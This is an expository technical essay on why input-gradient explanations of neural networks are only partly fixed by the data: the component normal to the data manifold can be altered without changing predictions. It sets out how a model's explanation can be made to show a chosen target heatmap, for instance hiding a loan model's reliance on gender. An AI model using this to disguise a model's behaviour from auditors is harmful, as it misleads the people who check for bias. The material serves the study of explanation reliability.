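# Why a neural network's input gradients can be changed without changing its predictions on data

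## Input gradients as explanations, and the geometry of data

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and returns one score for each class. A final softmax step turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The input gradient lists how fast one score changes as each input number changes slightly while the others stay fixed. Researchers have used it since about 2010 to explain individual predictions, usually by drawing it as a heatmap over the image. The score is most sensitive to the pixels with the largest entries in the gradient.

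In symbols, let $x \in \mathbb{R}^D$ be an input made of $D$ numbers and let $f(x)$ be the score of the class of interest, before the softmax. The input gradient is

$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_D}\right).$$

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) note in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that the gradient is conventionally taken of the network's output before the softmax. One reason is that the softmax flattens when a network is confident, so the gradient of the probability would shrink toward zero for the most confident predictions.

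The same paper gives the example of a bank that scores loan applicants with $f(x) = 0.9\,x_{\text{gender}} + 0.1\,x_{\text{income}}$, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income is on a similar scale. The gradient is $(0.9, 0.1)$ for every applicant, and anyone who sees it can tell that the model discriminates against women. A deep network is not linear, so its gradient varies with the input, and the gradient at $x$ describes the network only near $x$.

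### Explanation methods that use the gradient

An explanation, or attribution, is a vector that gives each input number a value for its part in a prediction. The raw gradient is the simplest case, but it measures sensitivity rather than contribution. A common fix is *input × gradient*, $x \odot \nabla f(x)$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For a man with an income of 0.5, applying this to the bank's model gives 0.9 for gender and 0.05 for income, which add up to his score of 0.95. The entries add up to the score for a linear model, but they need not for a general network.

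*Integrated Gradients* restores the accounting by averaging gradients along a straight line. It starts from a reference input $\bar{x}$, called the baseline (often an all-black image), and computes

$$(x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x})\big)\, dt.$$

The entries now add up to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, but they depend on gradients at every point between the baseline and the input, including points unlike anything in the training data.

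*SmoothGrad* also averages gradients, but over $n$ noisy copies of the input: $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_i)$, where each $\varepsilon_i$ is a fresh draw of random noise. The averaging is meant to smooth out the speckle that raw gradients of image classifiers tend to show.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) works differently. It puts a relevance of 1 on the predicted class and 0 on the others, then passes relevance backward through the network, layer by layer. Each unit hands its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to how much they contributed. In one widely used version, the $z^+$ rule, only positive weights count. Write $c_{ij} = a_i \max(w_{ij}, 0)$ for what unit $i$, with activation $a_i$, contributes to unit $j$ in the next layer through the weight $w_{ij}$ between them. Unit $i$ then receives the relevance

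$$R_i = \sum_j R_j\, \frac{c_{ij}}{\epsilon + \sum_k c_{kj}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. No gradient appears in the formula, though the weights and activations in it are the same ones that determine the gradient. The connection is closer for the $\epsilon$ rule, which uses all the weights instead of the positive ones. If the network has no bias terms and its units are ReLUs (they pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero), this rule reduces to input × gradient, up to an overall scale. Sarpong and Commey (2026) list that reduction in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

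Except for LRP's $z^+$ rule, these methods all use gradients, averages of gradients, or one of those multiplied by the input, so anything arbitrary in the gradient can affect them. Methods that use gradients can still give different explanations. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

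### Directions along the data and directions off it

With the same weights, 0.9 and 0.1, the two inputs could instead be readings from two accurate thermometers on the same wall. The readings always agree, so every data point lies on the line $x_1 = x_2$, although the input space is a plane. Raising both readings by the same amount moves a point along the line. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount moves it off the line at a right angle, where no data point ever lies.

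A data manifold is the general version of that line. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, describe a manifold as a smooth curve or surface generalized to any dimension $d$, inside a space of higher dimension $D$. It may bend, but near any point on it, $d$ coordinates are enough to specify a position on it. The tangent space at a point is the flat $d$-dimensional space that touches the manifold there. Tangent directions are the small changes that stay on the manifold (to a first approximation, if it is curved), and normal directions are the remaining $D - d$ directions, at right angles to the tangent space.

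For images, the input space has one axis per pixel value, and a whole image is a single point. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) builds on an image set called dSprites because its geometry is unusually easy to picture. Each image is 64 × 64 pixels and shows a square, an ellipse or a heart, which can vary in size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. Each shape therefore has its own manifold of dimension $d = 4$ in an input space of dimension $D = 4{,}096$. Moving a heart slightly to the right changes the pixels along its edges in a coordinated way, and this pattern of changes is a tangent direction. Brightening one background pixel far from the heart is a normal direction, since none of the four variations, made slightly, changes that pixel. There are 4,092 independent normal directions and only 4 tangent ones.

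The projection $P$ is the $D \times D$ matrix that keeps the tangent part of a vector and removes the normal part. If the columns of a matrix $T$ are $d$ perpendicular tangent directions of length 1, then $P = TT^\top$. On a curved manifold the tangent space tilts from point to point, so $P$ depends on $x$ (and for real data someone has to estimate it). With $P$ in hand, any gradient splits into two perpendicular pieces:

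$$\nabla f = P\nabla f + (I - P)\nabla f.$$

For a small step $v$, the score changes by about $\nabla f \cdot v$. If $v$ is a tangent step, the normal piece of the gradient contributes exactly zero to this product, so $P\nabla f$ alone determines how the score changes from one realistic input to a nearby one.

In the thermometer example, $T$ has the single column $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the gradient $(0.9, 0.1)$ splits into a tangent part of $(0.5, 0.5)$ and a normal part of $(0.4, -0.4)$. The raw gradient makes the first thermometer look nine times as important as the second, while the tangent part gives them equal weight. The raw gradient and the tangent part both correctly predict that the score rises by 1 when the room warms by one degree. No reading from that wall could determine the normal part.

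### The tangent fraction and its random baseline

How much of an explanation lies along the data? Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measure this for an explanation $E$ with the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert PE \rVert}{\lVert E \rVert},$$

the tangent fraction. It is 1 if the explanation lies wholly in the tangent space and 0 if it is wholly normal. For the thermometers it is $\sqrt{0.50/0.82} \approx 0.78$. The ratio compares lengths, and by Pythagoras it is the squares of the two parts that add up, so a tangent fraction of 0.5 means that only a quarter of the squared length is tangent.

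Even pure noise has a tangent fraction above zero, about $\sqrt{d/D}$. If a vector's $D$ entries are drawn independently from the same zero-mean normal distribution, rotating the axes doesn't change its distribution. We can therefore rotate them until the first $d$ axes span the tangent space, so that the tangent part consists of the first $d$ entries. Each entry accounts on average for $1/D$ of the squared length, so the tangent part accounts for $d/D$ of it, and the tangent fraction is roughly the square root of that share.

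In one of the tasks that Bordt and colleagues built, images of 32 × 32 pixels lie on a manifold of exactly 10 dimensions. With $d = 10$ and $D = 1{,}024$, the baseline is $\sqrt{10/1024} \approx 0.1$, and an explanation has to average well above that to count as systematically related to the data. Enlarging the same images to 256 × 256 pixels adds no variation, so $d$ stays at 10, but the baseline falls to 0.012. A tangent fraction therefore means little unless $d$ and $D$ are reported with it. For example, if $d$ were equal to $D$, every vector would have a tangent fraction of 1.

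The same arithmetic applies to SmoothGrad's noise. On the 32 × 32 task, about 99% of the squared length of each random step is normal to the data manifold, so SmoothGrad averages gradients at points that almost all lie off it.

### How low-dimensional real data are

The crudest way to check whether data lie near a low-dimensional subspace is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a dataset varies most and ranks them. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) applies PCA to two standard image datasets. CIFAR-10's small color photographs have 3,072 values each, but 98 components capture 90% of the variance and 216 capture 95%. MNIST's handwritten digits have 784 values each, and 86 components capture 90% of the variance and 153 capture 95%.

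These counts can be too low, because the 5% or 10% of variance that PCA leaves out may include fine detail that matters to a classifier. They can also be too high, because PCA can only fit flat spaces, and it may take a flat space of many more dimensions to contain a curved manifold. In an extreme example from *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022), a probabilistic form of PCA estimates 98 dimensions for a one-dimensional curve that twists through 100-dimensional space.

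Estimators of intrinsic dimension try to count the curved dimensions directly. Many of them rely on the distances between neighboring data points. On a $d$-dimensional surface the number of points within a radius $r$ grows like $r^d$, so the spacing of a point's nearest neighbors carries information about $d$. If $T_j(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbor, the maximum-likelihood estimate at $x$ is

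$$\hat{d}(x) = \frac{k-1}{\sum_{j<k} \big(\log T_k(x) - \log T_j(x)\big)}.$$

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) averaged a version of this estimate over whole datasets in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 values per image, they got between 26 and 43 dimensions, depending on the number of neighbors $k$. To check the method, they generated artificial dog pictures from 10 freely varying numbers, and the estimates were around 10.

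That check doesn't cover the higher dimensions, where the estimator is inaccurate. Stanczuk and colleagues tested it on synthetic images of known dimension and got 8 or 9 when the truth was 10, but only 34 to 40 when the truth was 100. Their own method uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. Close to the manifold, the model's correction to a slightly noisy image points almost straight back at the manifold, so a large set of such corrections spans the normal directions. The remaining directions are tangent, and counting them gave 98 and 100 on the 100-dimensional test sets. On MNIST, the method gave far higher estimates than nearest neighbors do. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, by Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), reports similarly high estimates from a different diffusion-based method, but when they switched to a more powerful network design, their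 automatic rule for reading off the dimension stopped giving sensible answers.

*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) compared five neighbor-based estimates on single classes of images, such as one digit or one animal.

| Estimates | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope and colleagues, nearest neighbors | 7–13 | 13–26 | 26–43 |
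| Huang and colleagues, neighbor distances and angles, single classes | 12–20 | 16–34 | 21–59 |
| Stanczuk and colleagues, diffusion model, single digits | 66–152 | | |
| Kamkari and colleagues, diffusion model | about 130 | | |

*Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites an even lower figure, from a network that compressed MNIST digits into 5 numbers and reconstructed them accurately. Preprocessing also affects the results. When Huang and colleagues evened out the contrast of ImageNet's koala pictures, one of their dimension estimates rose from 25 to 72.

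Nobody knows the true dimension of real image data, so the disagreement is hard to settle. It matters in practice because the random baseline for MNIST's tangent fraction depends on the dimension. The baseline is 0.08 with 5 dimensions and 0.44 with 152, so a measured fraction of 0.3 would be well above random in the first case and below it in the second.

### The manifold is an idealization

Real data probably don't lie on a smooth surface of one fixed dimension. Pope and colleagues concede that nobody can be sure a given dataset resembles a sample of points on or near a manifold. Camera noise alone is enough to move every photograph off a perfectly thin surface. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) therefore gives the manifold some thickness and allows the data to fall into separate pieces with different dimensions. In *Learning normalized image densities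 via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) found that local dimension changes substantially with an image's content, which they treat as evidence against the hypothesis that images lie on or near a low-dimensional surface. For language models, the statistical tests in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reject a smooth manifold for the vectors that represent words and word fragments.

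Dimension also depends on the scale at which one views the data. Kamkari and colleagues illustrate this with points on the surface of a thin doughnut, which looks two-dimensional up close and like a one-dimensional circle from far away. Real data vary a lot in some directions, a little in others and hardly at all in the rest, so whoever builds $P$ has to choose which directions to count as tangent and which as normal.

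Anders and colleagues assume that the data lie on a manifold and that $d/D$ is much smaller than 1. If the nearest-neighbor estimates are even roughly right, ImageNet easily meets the second assumption, with fewer than one in a thousand directions running along the data. MNIST fits less well, but even at 152 dimensions, about four out of five directions in its pixel space are normal to the manifold.

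## Why agreement on the data leaves part of the gradient free

Suppose a model has two inputs, and in every data point the second is a fixed multiple of the first, $x_2 = \delta x_1$. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint on forecasting models, compares two models of such data:

$$f_1(x) = \beta x_2, \qquad f_3(x) = \beta x_2 + \gamma\,(x_2 - \delta x_1).$$

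The term in parentheses is zero at every data point, so the two models make the same forecasts on the data. Their derivatives with respect to $x_1$ are $0$ and $-\gamma\delta$.

With $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = \gamma = 0.5$, the second input is always half the first, and the models become $f_1 = x_2$ and $f_3 = 1.5x_2 - 0.25x_1$. At the data point $(2, 1)$ both give 1, but their gradients are $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.25, 1.5)$. Someone who saw the first gradient would conclude that the model ignores $x_1$, and someone who saw the second would conclude that raising $x_1$ lowers the forecast. The forecasts differ only when $x_2$ is not half of $x_1$, as at $(2, 2)$, where $f_1$ gives 2 and $f_3$ gives 2.5.

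The preprint tested four gradient-based methods on both models. All four gave $x_1$ a score of 0 under $f_1$. Under $f_3$, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad gave it 0.25 in absolute value, while Integrated Gradients and a variant for time series gave it 0.20. SmoothGrad doesn't help because $f_3$ is linear, so its gradient is the same at every noisy copy of the input. The preprint counts all the nonzero scores as errors because it holds that models which agree on the data should get the same explanation. But the data give no reason to prefer 0 over any other value, since each value of $\gamma$ gives the same forecasts with a different gradient. If $\gamma = -1$, for example, then $f_3 = 0.5x_1$, and the gradient is 0 for $x_2$ instead.

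Statisticians call a quantity unidentifiable when more than one value of it fits the observations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats manipulable explanations, along with several other failures of interpretability methods, as examples of unidentifiability.

### What agreement does fix

The gradients $(0, 1)$, $(-0.25, 1.5)$ and $(0.5, 0)$ each have a dot product of 0.5 with $(1, 0.5)$, the step along the data, because each model's forecast rises by 0.5 when the inputs change by that step. All three gradients therefore have the same tangent part, $(0.4, 0.2)$, and differ only in their normal parts.

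The same holds on a curved manifold $S$. Let $f$ and $g$ be two models that agree everywhere on $S$, and let $c(t)$ be a curve inside $S$ that passes through $x$ at $t = 0$ with velocity $u$. Then $f(c(t)) = g(c(t))$ for all $t$, and differentiating both sides at $t = 0$ gives

$$\nabla f(x)\cdot u = \nabla g(x)\cdot u.$$

Curves inside $S$ can pass through $x$ with any tangent velocity, so $P\nabla f(x) = P\nabla g(x)$. No curve inside $S$ has a velocity component normal to $S$, so this argument does not constrain the normal part of the gradients.

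The argument requires the scores to agree, which for a classifier is a stronger condition than giving the same probabilities. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same function $a(x)$ to every class's score changes no probability anywhere. But it adds $\nabla a$, including its tangent part, to the gradient of each score. Two classifiers with identical probabilities can therefore have different tangent gradients for the same class's score. This problem goes away if one takes the gradient of the difference between two classes' scores or, like Anders and colleagues, requires the scores themselves to match.

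For flat data, it takes one line to show that the normal part is completely free. Suppose the data lie in a flat $d$-dimensional space, and let $\hat{w}_1, \dots, \hat{w}_{D-d}$ be perpendicular normal vectors of length 1. Every data point then satisfies $\hat{w}_i \cdot x = b_i$ for some constants $b_i$. Adding

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(\hat{w}_i\cdot x - b_i)$$

to any model changes nothing on the data and adds $\sum_i \lambda_i \hat{w}_i$ to the gradient. By choosing the numbers $\lambda_i$, one can make this any normal vector at all. The model $f_3$ is the case with one normal direction.

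### The extension theorem

On a curved manifold, the normal directions turn from point to point, so no single linear term will do. Anders and colleagues prove that the freedom survives anyway. Let $S$ be a smooth $d$-dimensional manifold in $\mathbb{R}^D$ that contains all its limit points, and let $f$ be a smooth function on $S$. For each $x$ in $S$, choose any normal vector $v(x)$, as long as the choice varies smoothly with $x$. Then some smooth function $F$ on the whole of $\mathbb{R}^D$ equals $f$ on $S$ and satisfies

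$$\nabla F(x) = \nabla_S f(x) + v(x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ in } S,$$

where $\nabla_S f$ is the tangent gradient, which depends only on the values of $f$ on $S$.

There is a short proof that uses the nearest point on the manifold. Write $\pi(x)$ for the point of $S$ closest to $x$, and define

$$F(x) = f(\pi(x)) + v(\pi(x))\cdot\big(x - \pi(x)\big).$$

The first term copies the score of the nearest point on the manifold, and the second adds the slope we want in the normal directions. If $x$ is on $S$, then $\pi(x) = x$, so $F(x) = f(x)$.

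The gradient of $F$ depends on how the nearest point $\pi(x)$ moves when $x$ moves. Leobacher and Steinicke (2018), in *Existence, Uniqueness and Regularity of the Projection onto Differentiable Manifolds*, prove that close to a smooth manifold the nearest point is unique and varies smoothly, and that the derivative of $\pi$ at a point of the manifold is the projection $P$. A small step $u$ from a point $x$ of $S$ therefore moves the nearest point by $Pu$, up to terms of order $\lVert u\rVert^2$. The first term of $F$ changes by $\nabla_S f\cdot Pu$, which equals $\nabla_S f\cdot u$. In the second term, $x - \pi(x)$ grows from zero to $(I-P)u$, so the term changes by $v(x)\cdot(I-P)u$, which equals $v(x)\cdot u$ because $v$ is normal. The change in $v$ has only a second-order effect because it multiplies $x - \pi(x)$, which is already small. Adding the changes in the two terms gives the gradient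 in the theorem.

For example, let $S$ be the unit circle in the plane, and describe a point by its angle $\theta$ and its distance $\rho$ from the center. The nearest point on the circle has the same angle, so the formula becomes

$$F = f(\theta) + v(\theta)\,(\rho - 1),$$

where $v(\theta)$ is now just a number, the outward slope. It could be 5 on the right side of the circle and −5 on the left, with a smooth transition in between, and the scores on the circle would be the same as before.

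The formula breaks down at the center, which is equally far from every point of the circle. *Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives* (2026) works inside a tube around the manifold in which the nearest point is unique and varies smoothly. The radius of this tube is the manifold's *reach*, and for a circle it is the circle's own radius. To extend $F$ to the whole space, we can multiply the formula by a smooth cutoff that equals 1 near $S$ and falls to 0 before the edge of the tube. The cutoff is constant near $S$, so it doesn't affect the scores or gradients there. (If the manifold is unbounded, the tube may have to get narrower as one goes along it.)

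Anders and colleagues prove the theorem patch by patch instead. Around each point of $S$ they choose a "slice chart", coordinates in which the manifold is the set where the last $D-d$ coordinates are zero. Within each patch they add a linear term in those coordinates, as in the flat case. They then blend the patches with smooth weights that add up to 1, each of which is zero outside its own patch. The changing weights don't affect the gradient on $S$. All the patches' functions equal $f$ there, so the derivatives of the weights contribute $f$ times the derivative of their sum, which is zero because the sum is constant. The coordinates must leave the manifold at right angles for $v$ to be the normal gradient, which the nearest-point formula ensures automatically.

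They couldn't find the theorem in the literature, though they suspected that differential geometers would consider it obvious. A version for functions with one continuous derivative does follow from a classical theorem of Hassler Whitney, which Azagra and Mudarra (2015), in *Whitney Extension Theorems for convex functions of the classes $C^1$ and $C^{1,\omega}$*, restate. On a compact set, one can prescribe values $f$ and continuous gradients $G$ together whenever

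$$\frac{f(z) - f(y) - G(y)\cdot(z-y)}{\lVert z-y\rVert} \to 0$$

uniformly as the points $z$ and $y$ of the set approach each other. On a smooth manifold, the step between two nearby points is almost tangent, and its normal part is only of order $\lVert z-y\rVert^2$. The normal part of $G$ therefore contributes at most a term of order $\lVert z-y\rVert$ to the fraction, which goes to zero whatever $G$'s normal part is. So Whitney's condition restricts only the tangent part.

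### How closely a model can match a target explanation

Suppose someone wants a model to display a target explanation $h$ while keeping the scores of an original model $g$ on the data. The natural choice is to give the new model $\tilde{g}$ the target's own normal part, $v = (I-P)h$. The error that remains is

$$\nabla\tilde{g} - h = P\nabla g + (I-P)h - h = P(\nabla g - h),$$

and its mean square over the $D$ inputs is $\lVert P(\nabla g - h)\rVert^2/D$.

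Anders and colleagues' second theorem bounds this mean squared error by $d/D$. They first rescale the model and the target to keep every entry of both explanations within ±0.5, so corresponding entries differ by at most 1. (If $C$ is the largest entry, this means dividing by $2C$. In their appendix, they divide by $C$, which gives entries within ±1 and a bound of $4d/D$.) In coordinates whose first $d$ axes are tangent, at most $d$ entries of the error are nonzero, and each has a square of at most 1. Averaging over all $D$ entries gives the bound, which is about 0.01 for 32 × 32 pixel images on a 10-dimensional manifold.

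However, a heatmap's entries belong to pixels, and pixel axes are generally neither tangent nor normal. Rotating the axes preserves a vector's length but can change its largest entry a lot. Suppose that a set of 32 × 32 images varies only in overall brightness. Then $d = 1$, and the tangent direction has the same entry at every pixel. Let the model's gradient be 0.5 and the target −0.5 at every pixel. Both satisfy the ±0.5 condition in pixel coordinates, but both are wholly tangent, so the manipulation can't move the model's gradient toward the target. The error is 1 at every pixel, so the mean squared error is also 1, about a thousand times the supposed bound of $1/1024$.

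In the rotated coordinates, the same gradient has a single nonzero entry of 16, so we have to divide everything by 32 to bring it within ±0.5. The theorem then holds, but the bound is so weak that a blank heatmap would also satisfy it.

A better question is whether the heatmap has the right shape, since people usually rescale heatmaps before displaying them. Ignoring scale also gives the manipulator another option, which is to multiply the normal part by a large number $c$:

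$$\nabla\tilde{g} = P\nabla g + c\,(I-P)h.$$

One manipulated version of the bank's scoring rule uses a multiplier of 1,000. As $c$ grows, the original model's tangent gradient becomes negligible by comparison, and the cosine similarity between the displayed explanation and the target approaches $\sqrt{1-\tau^2}$, where $\tau$ is the target's tangent fraction. A smaller $c$ can give a somewhat higher similarity if the model's tangent gradient already resembles the target's.

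For a target unrelated to the tangent directions, $\tau^2$ is about $d/D$, as it is for a random vector. The similarity can then reach 0.995 on the 32 × 32 images with 10 dimensions. On MNIST, it can reach about 0.90 even if the data has 152 dimensions, the highest estimate for a single digit. But if the target lies entirely in the tangent directions, adding a normal gradient can't bring the explanation closer to it.

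In the forecasting example, suppose someone wants an explanation proportional to $(-1, 0)$, as if only $x_1$ mattered and raising it lowered the forecast. Every available gradient has a dot product of 0.5 with the data direction $(1, 0.5)$, but the target's dot product is negative, so no choice of $\gamma$ can produce it. Even a very large normal gradient gives a cosine similarity with the target of at most about 0.45.

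I would read $d/D$ as a rule of thumb for targets unrelated to the data. A recognizable picture may not be such a target, because tangent directions for images are also coordinated patterns, and a picture could overlap with them more than random noise would.

Anders and colleagues extend the theorem to two other methods. For input × gradient, the gradient has to approximate $h_i/x_i$ at each pixel, which is impossible where $x_i = 0$. Such a pixel scores zero under every model, so they either shift the data or rule out targets that are nonzero there. For the $\epsilon$ rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, they rely on its equivalence to input × gradient in ReLU networks. This step has a gap because the extension theorem gives only a smooth function, while the $\epsilon$ rule is defined only for a network with layers.

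### Agreement at finitely many points

Both theorems concern models that agree on the whole manifold, but anyone comparing two models can check only finitely many points. Agreement at finitely many points does not determine the derivative in any direction, tangent or normal. For each data point $x_i$, one can add to the model the function $a_i\cdot(x - x_i)$, multiplied by a cutoff that falls from 1 at $x_i$ to 0 before reaching any other data point. The product is zero at every data point, and it adds $a_i$ to the gradient at $x_i$, for any vector $a_i$.

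With few enough points, adding a linear term can change a function's gradient without changing its values at those points. The differences between $n$ points span at most $n-1$ directions. If $v$ is perpendicular to all of them, then $F(x) + t\,v\cdot(x - x_1)$ has the same value as $F$ at every point, for any number $t$. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes this argument about scores that researchers use to find meaningful features inside language models. With two prompts, varying $t$ can give the attribution any real value. A linear term is less useful for image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images and only 784 pixels, so apart from pixels that never vary, few, if any, directions are perpendicular to all the differences between images, and the added function has to be curved.

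In practice, the tangent gradient is fixed by a combination of dense data and smooth models. Suppose the scores of two models differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at two data points, which are a distance $r$ apart along a path in the manifold. Suppose also that the slope of the difference changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance along the path. Then at the first point, the models' slopes along the path differ by at most

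$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{r} + \frac{Lr}{2}.$$

If the models agree exactly, only the second term remains, and it shrinks as the points get closer together. But points in many dimensions are rarely close together. Nearest-neighbor estimates put ImageNet's dimension at 26 or more, and ten positions along each of 26 directions would require $10^{26}$ images. Even if MNIST has only 10 dimensions, its 60,000 images are enough for only three positions per direction. Anders and colleagues found that the nearest neighbors of a CIFAR-10 image are not small deformations of it.

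Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, consider the opposite extreme of unlimited data and an infinitely wide network. In that limit, the trained network matches the true function on the whole manifold, so its tangent gradient is correct. The normal gradient remains unconstrained and can be much larger than the tangent one. They suggest that accurate networks trained on large datasets may come close to this limit. Given the counts above, that seems doubtful for photographs unless the networks are very smooth between data points.

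### Data that stray from the manifold

Noise in the data reduces this freedom. Suppose each data point is a point on the manifold plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every normal direction. Adding a normal gradient $v$ then shifts the scores with a standard deviation of about $\lVert v\rVert\sigma$. The points are about $\sigma\sqrt{D-d}$ from the manifold, which is much further than $\sigma$, but most of that displacement is perpendicular to $v$. Keeping the typical shift below some tolerance $s$ therefore limits $\lVert v\rVert$ to about $s/\sigma$.

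This limit can still allow a large normal gradient. Storing brightness in 256 steps, on a scale from 0 to 1, introduces rounding errors with a standard deviation of about 0.001. With a normal gradient of length 10, these errors would shift the score by only about 0.01. Camera noise is usually larger, and it tightens the limit in proportion.

If noise spreads the data over a region of full dimension, exact agreement leaves no part of the gradient free, because two smooth models that agree throughout such a region have the same gradient there. Approximate agreement still leaves some freedom, but a larger normal gradient increases the disagreement on the data. The large multiplier $c$ in the manipulation above has the same effect.

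He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, work out how much data it takes for noise to control the normal gradient. Their simplest case is a linear regression with one tangent input and one normal input. The labels depend only on the tangent input, and the normal input is pure noise of size $\sigma$. If $\sigma = 0$, every normal weight fits the $N$ training points equally well. If $\sigma > 0$, there is a single best weight, but its typical size is

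$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{N}}.$$

By chance, the noise correlates slightly with the part of the labels that the tangent input can't fit, by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. Because the normal input is small, using this correlation to fit the labels requires a large weight. With $\sigma = 0.01$, it takes about 10,000 points to bring the normal weight down to order 1, and a million to bring it down to order 0.1. If the labels are exactly linear in the tangent input, nothing is left to fit and the best normal weight is zero. In the experiments, ReLU networks needed far more data than linear ones to control the normal gradient.

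### Networks of a fixed design

The extension theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but a given type of model may be unable to represent it. A linear model on the unit circle has no freedom, even though every point of the circle has a normal direction, because two linear functions that agree at three points of the circle agree everywhere. A quadratic model can add $c\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1)$, which is zero on the circle and has an outward slope of $2c$ at every point of it. A cubic model can replace $c$ with $c + a\cdot x$, which lets the slope vary around the circle. Richer model classes get closer to the arbitrary $v(\theta)$ of the theorem.

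Azagra and Mudarra give an example in which requiring convexity rules out every differentiable function that fits the data. The data are five points on the real line, zero and two points on each side of it, with each point assigned its absolute value. Infinitely many polynomials fit these values, but no differentiable convex function does. A convex function that fits them must equal $|x|$ between the outermost points, so it has a corner at zero.

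A wide enough neural network can come close to any extension. *Neural network guided adjoint computations in dual weighted residual error estimation* (2021) restates a theorem by Pinkus that networks with one hidden layer and suitable smooth activations can approximate a function and its derivatives together, as closely as desired, on any compact set. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) gives a similar result for ReLU networks and first derivatives. Neither result applies to a network of fixed size, and approximation only makes the scores on the data nearly equal. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that they can't write down the manipulated model for a general network and curved data, so they train one to approximate it.

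In some directions, though, an ordinary network's gradient can be changed without changing its predictions on the data at all. He and colleagues trained a digit classifier on MNIST to 98.14% accuracy and found the direction in pixel space along which the images vary least. They then changed the first layer's weights to alter only its response to that direction. For an image of a 2, the score for the digit 2 stayed the same however large the change was, and moved only when they also shifted the image along that direction. The same change is possible in any network with a fully connected first layer, because later layers receive the input only through the first layer's output. But this is again the flat case, since essentially no MNIST image varies along the chosen direction. A direction that is normal to the data at one image and tangent at another would be harder to use, because changing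 the network's response to it would alter other predictions.

The type of model also affects the explanation, even without deliberate manipulation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models on 24 datasets. In more than a third of cases, explanations of models with identical predictions attributed importance to different features, and explanations of tree-based models differed systematically from those of linear ones. The explanations came from SHAP and LIME, which alter the inputs and record how the output changes, so the figure doesn't directly apply to gradients.

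## What ordinary training leaves in the unconstrained directions

The data don't determine the normal part of the gradient, but it still has some particular value in every trained network, even one that nobody has tampered with. In the simplest cases, that value is left over from the network's random initial weights.

Suppose we train a linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ to predict the temperature from the two thermometers. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the prediction error. For a linear model, each step is a multiple of a data point. The two readings are always equal, so every step adds the same amount to both weights, and the difference between the weights never changes. A model that starts at $(0.3, -0.5)$ therefore ends at $(0.9, 0.1)$, while one that starts at $(-0.2, 0.4)$ ends at $(0.2, 0.8)$. Both predict the temperature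 perfectly. The first model seems to rely mainly on thermometer 1 and the other mainly on thermometer 2, but only because they started with different weights.

### Why part of the weights never moves

Melamed and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in a small neural network. Theirs has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m u_i \max(w_i\cdot x,\, 0),$$

where $w_i$ holds the $D$ input weights of neuron $i$ and $u_i$ is its output weight. There are two classes, and the sign of $f$ is the prediction. The data lie in a flat $d$-dimensional subspace through the origin.

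The derivative of $f(x)$ with respect to $w_i$ at a training point $x$ is $u_i x$ if neuron $i$ is active, meaning that $w_i\cdot x$ is positive, and zero otherwise. The training loss depends on the weights only through $f$, so its derivative at each training point is also a multiple of $x$. Every update to $w_i$ is therefore a combination of data points and lies in the data subspace. The normal part of the weights, $\hat{w}_i = (I-P)w_i$, keeps its initial random value.

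The input gradient at a data point $x_0$ is the sum of $u_i w_i$ over the active neurons, so its normal part is the sum of $u_i\hat{w}_i$ over the same neurons. Under the standard initialization, each entry of $w_i$ is a random draw with mean 0 and variance $1/D$, and the output weights are $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. Let $k$ be the number of active neurons at $x_0$ and $\ell = D-d$ the number of normal directions. Adding up $k$ independent draws gives a variance of $k/(mD)$ in each normal direction, and hence an average squared length of $k\ell/(mD)$. (Which neurons are active depends only on the tangent parts of their weights, so picking out the active ones doesn't bias the normal parts.) The theorem gives a slightly smaller value as a guaranteed minimum. With probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$,

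$$\lVert (I-P)\nabla f(x_0)\rVert \ge \sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2mD}}.$$

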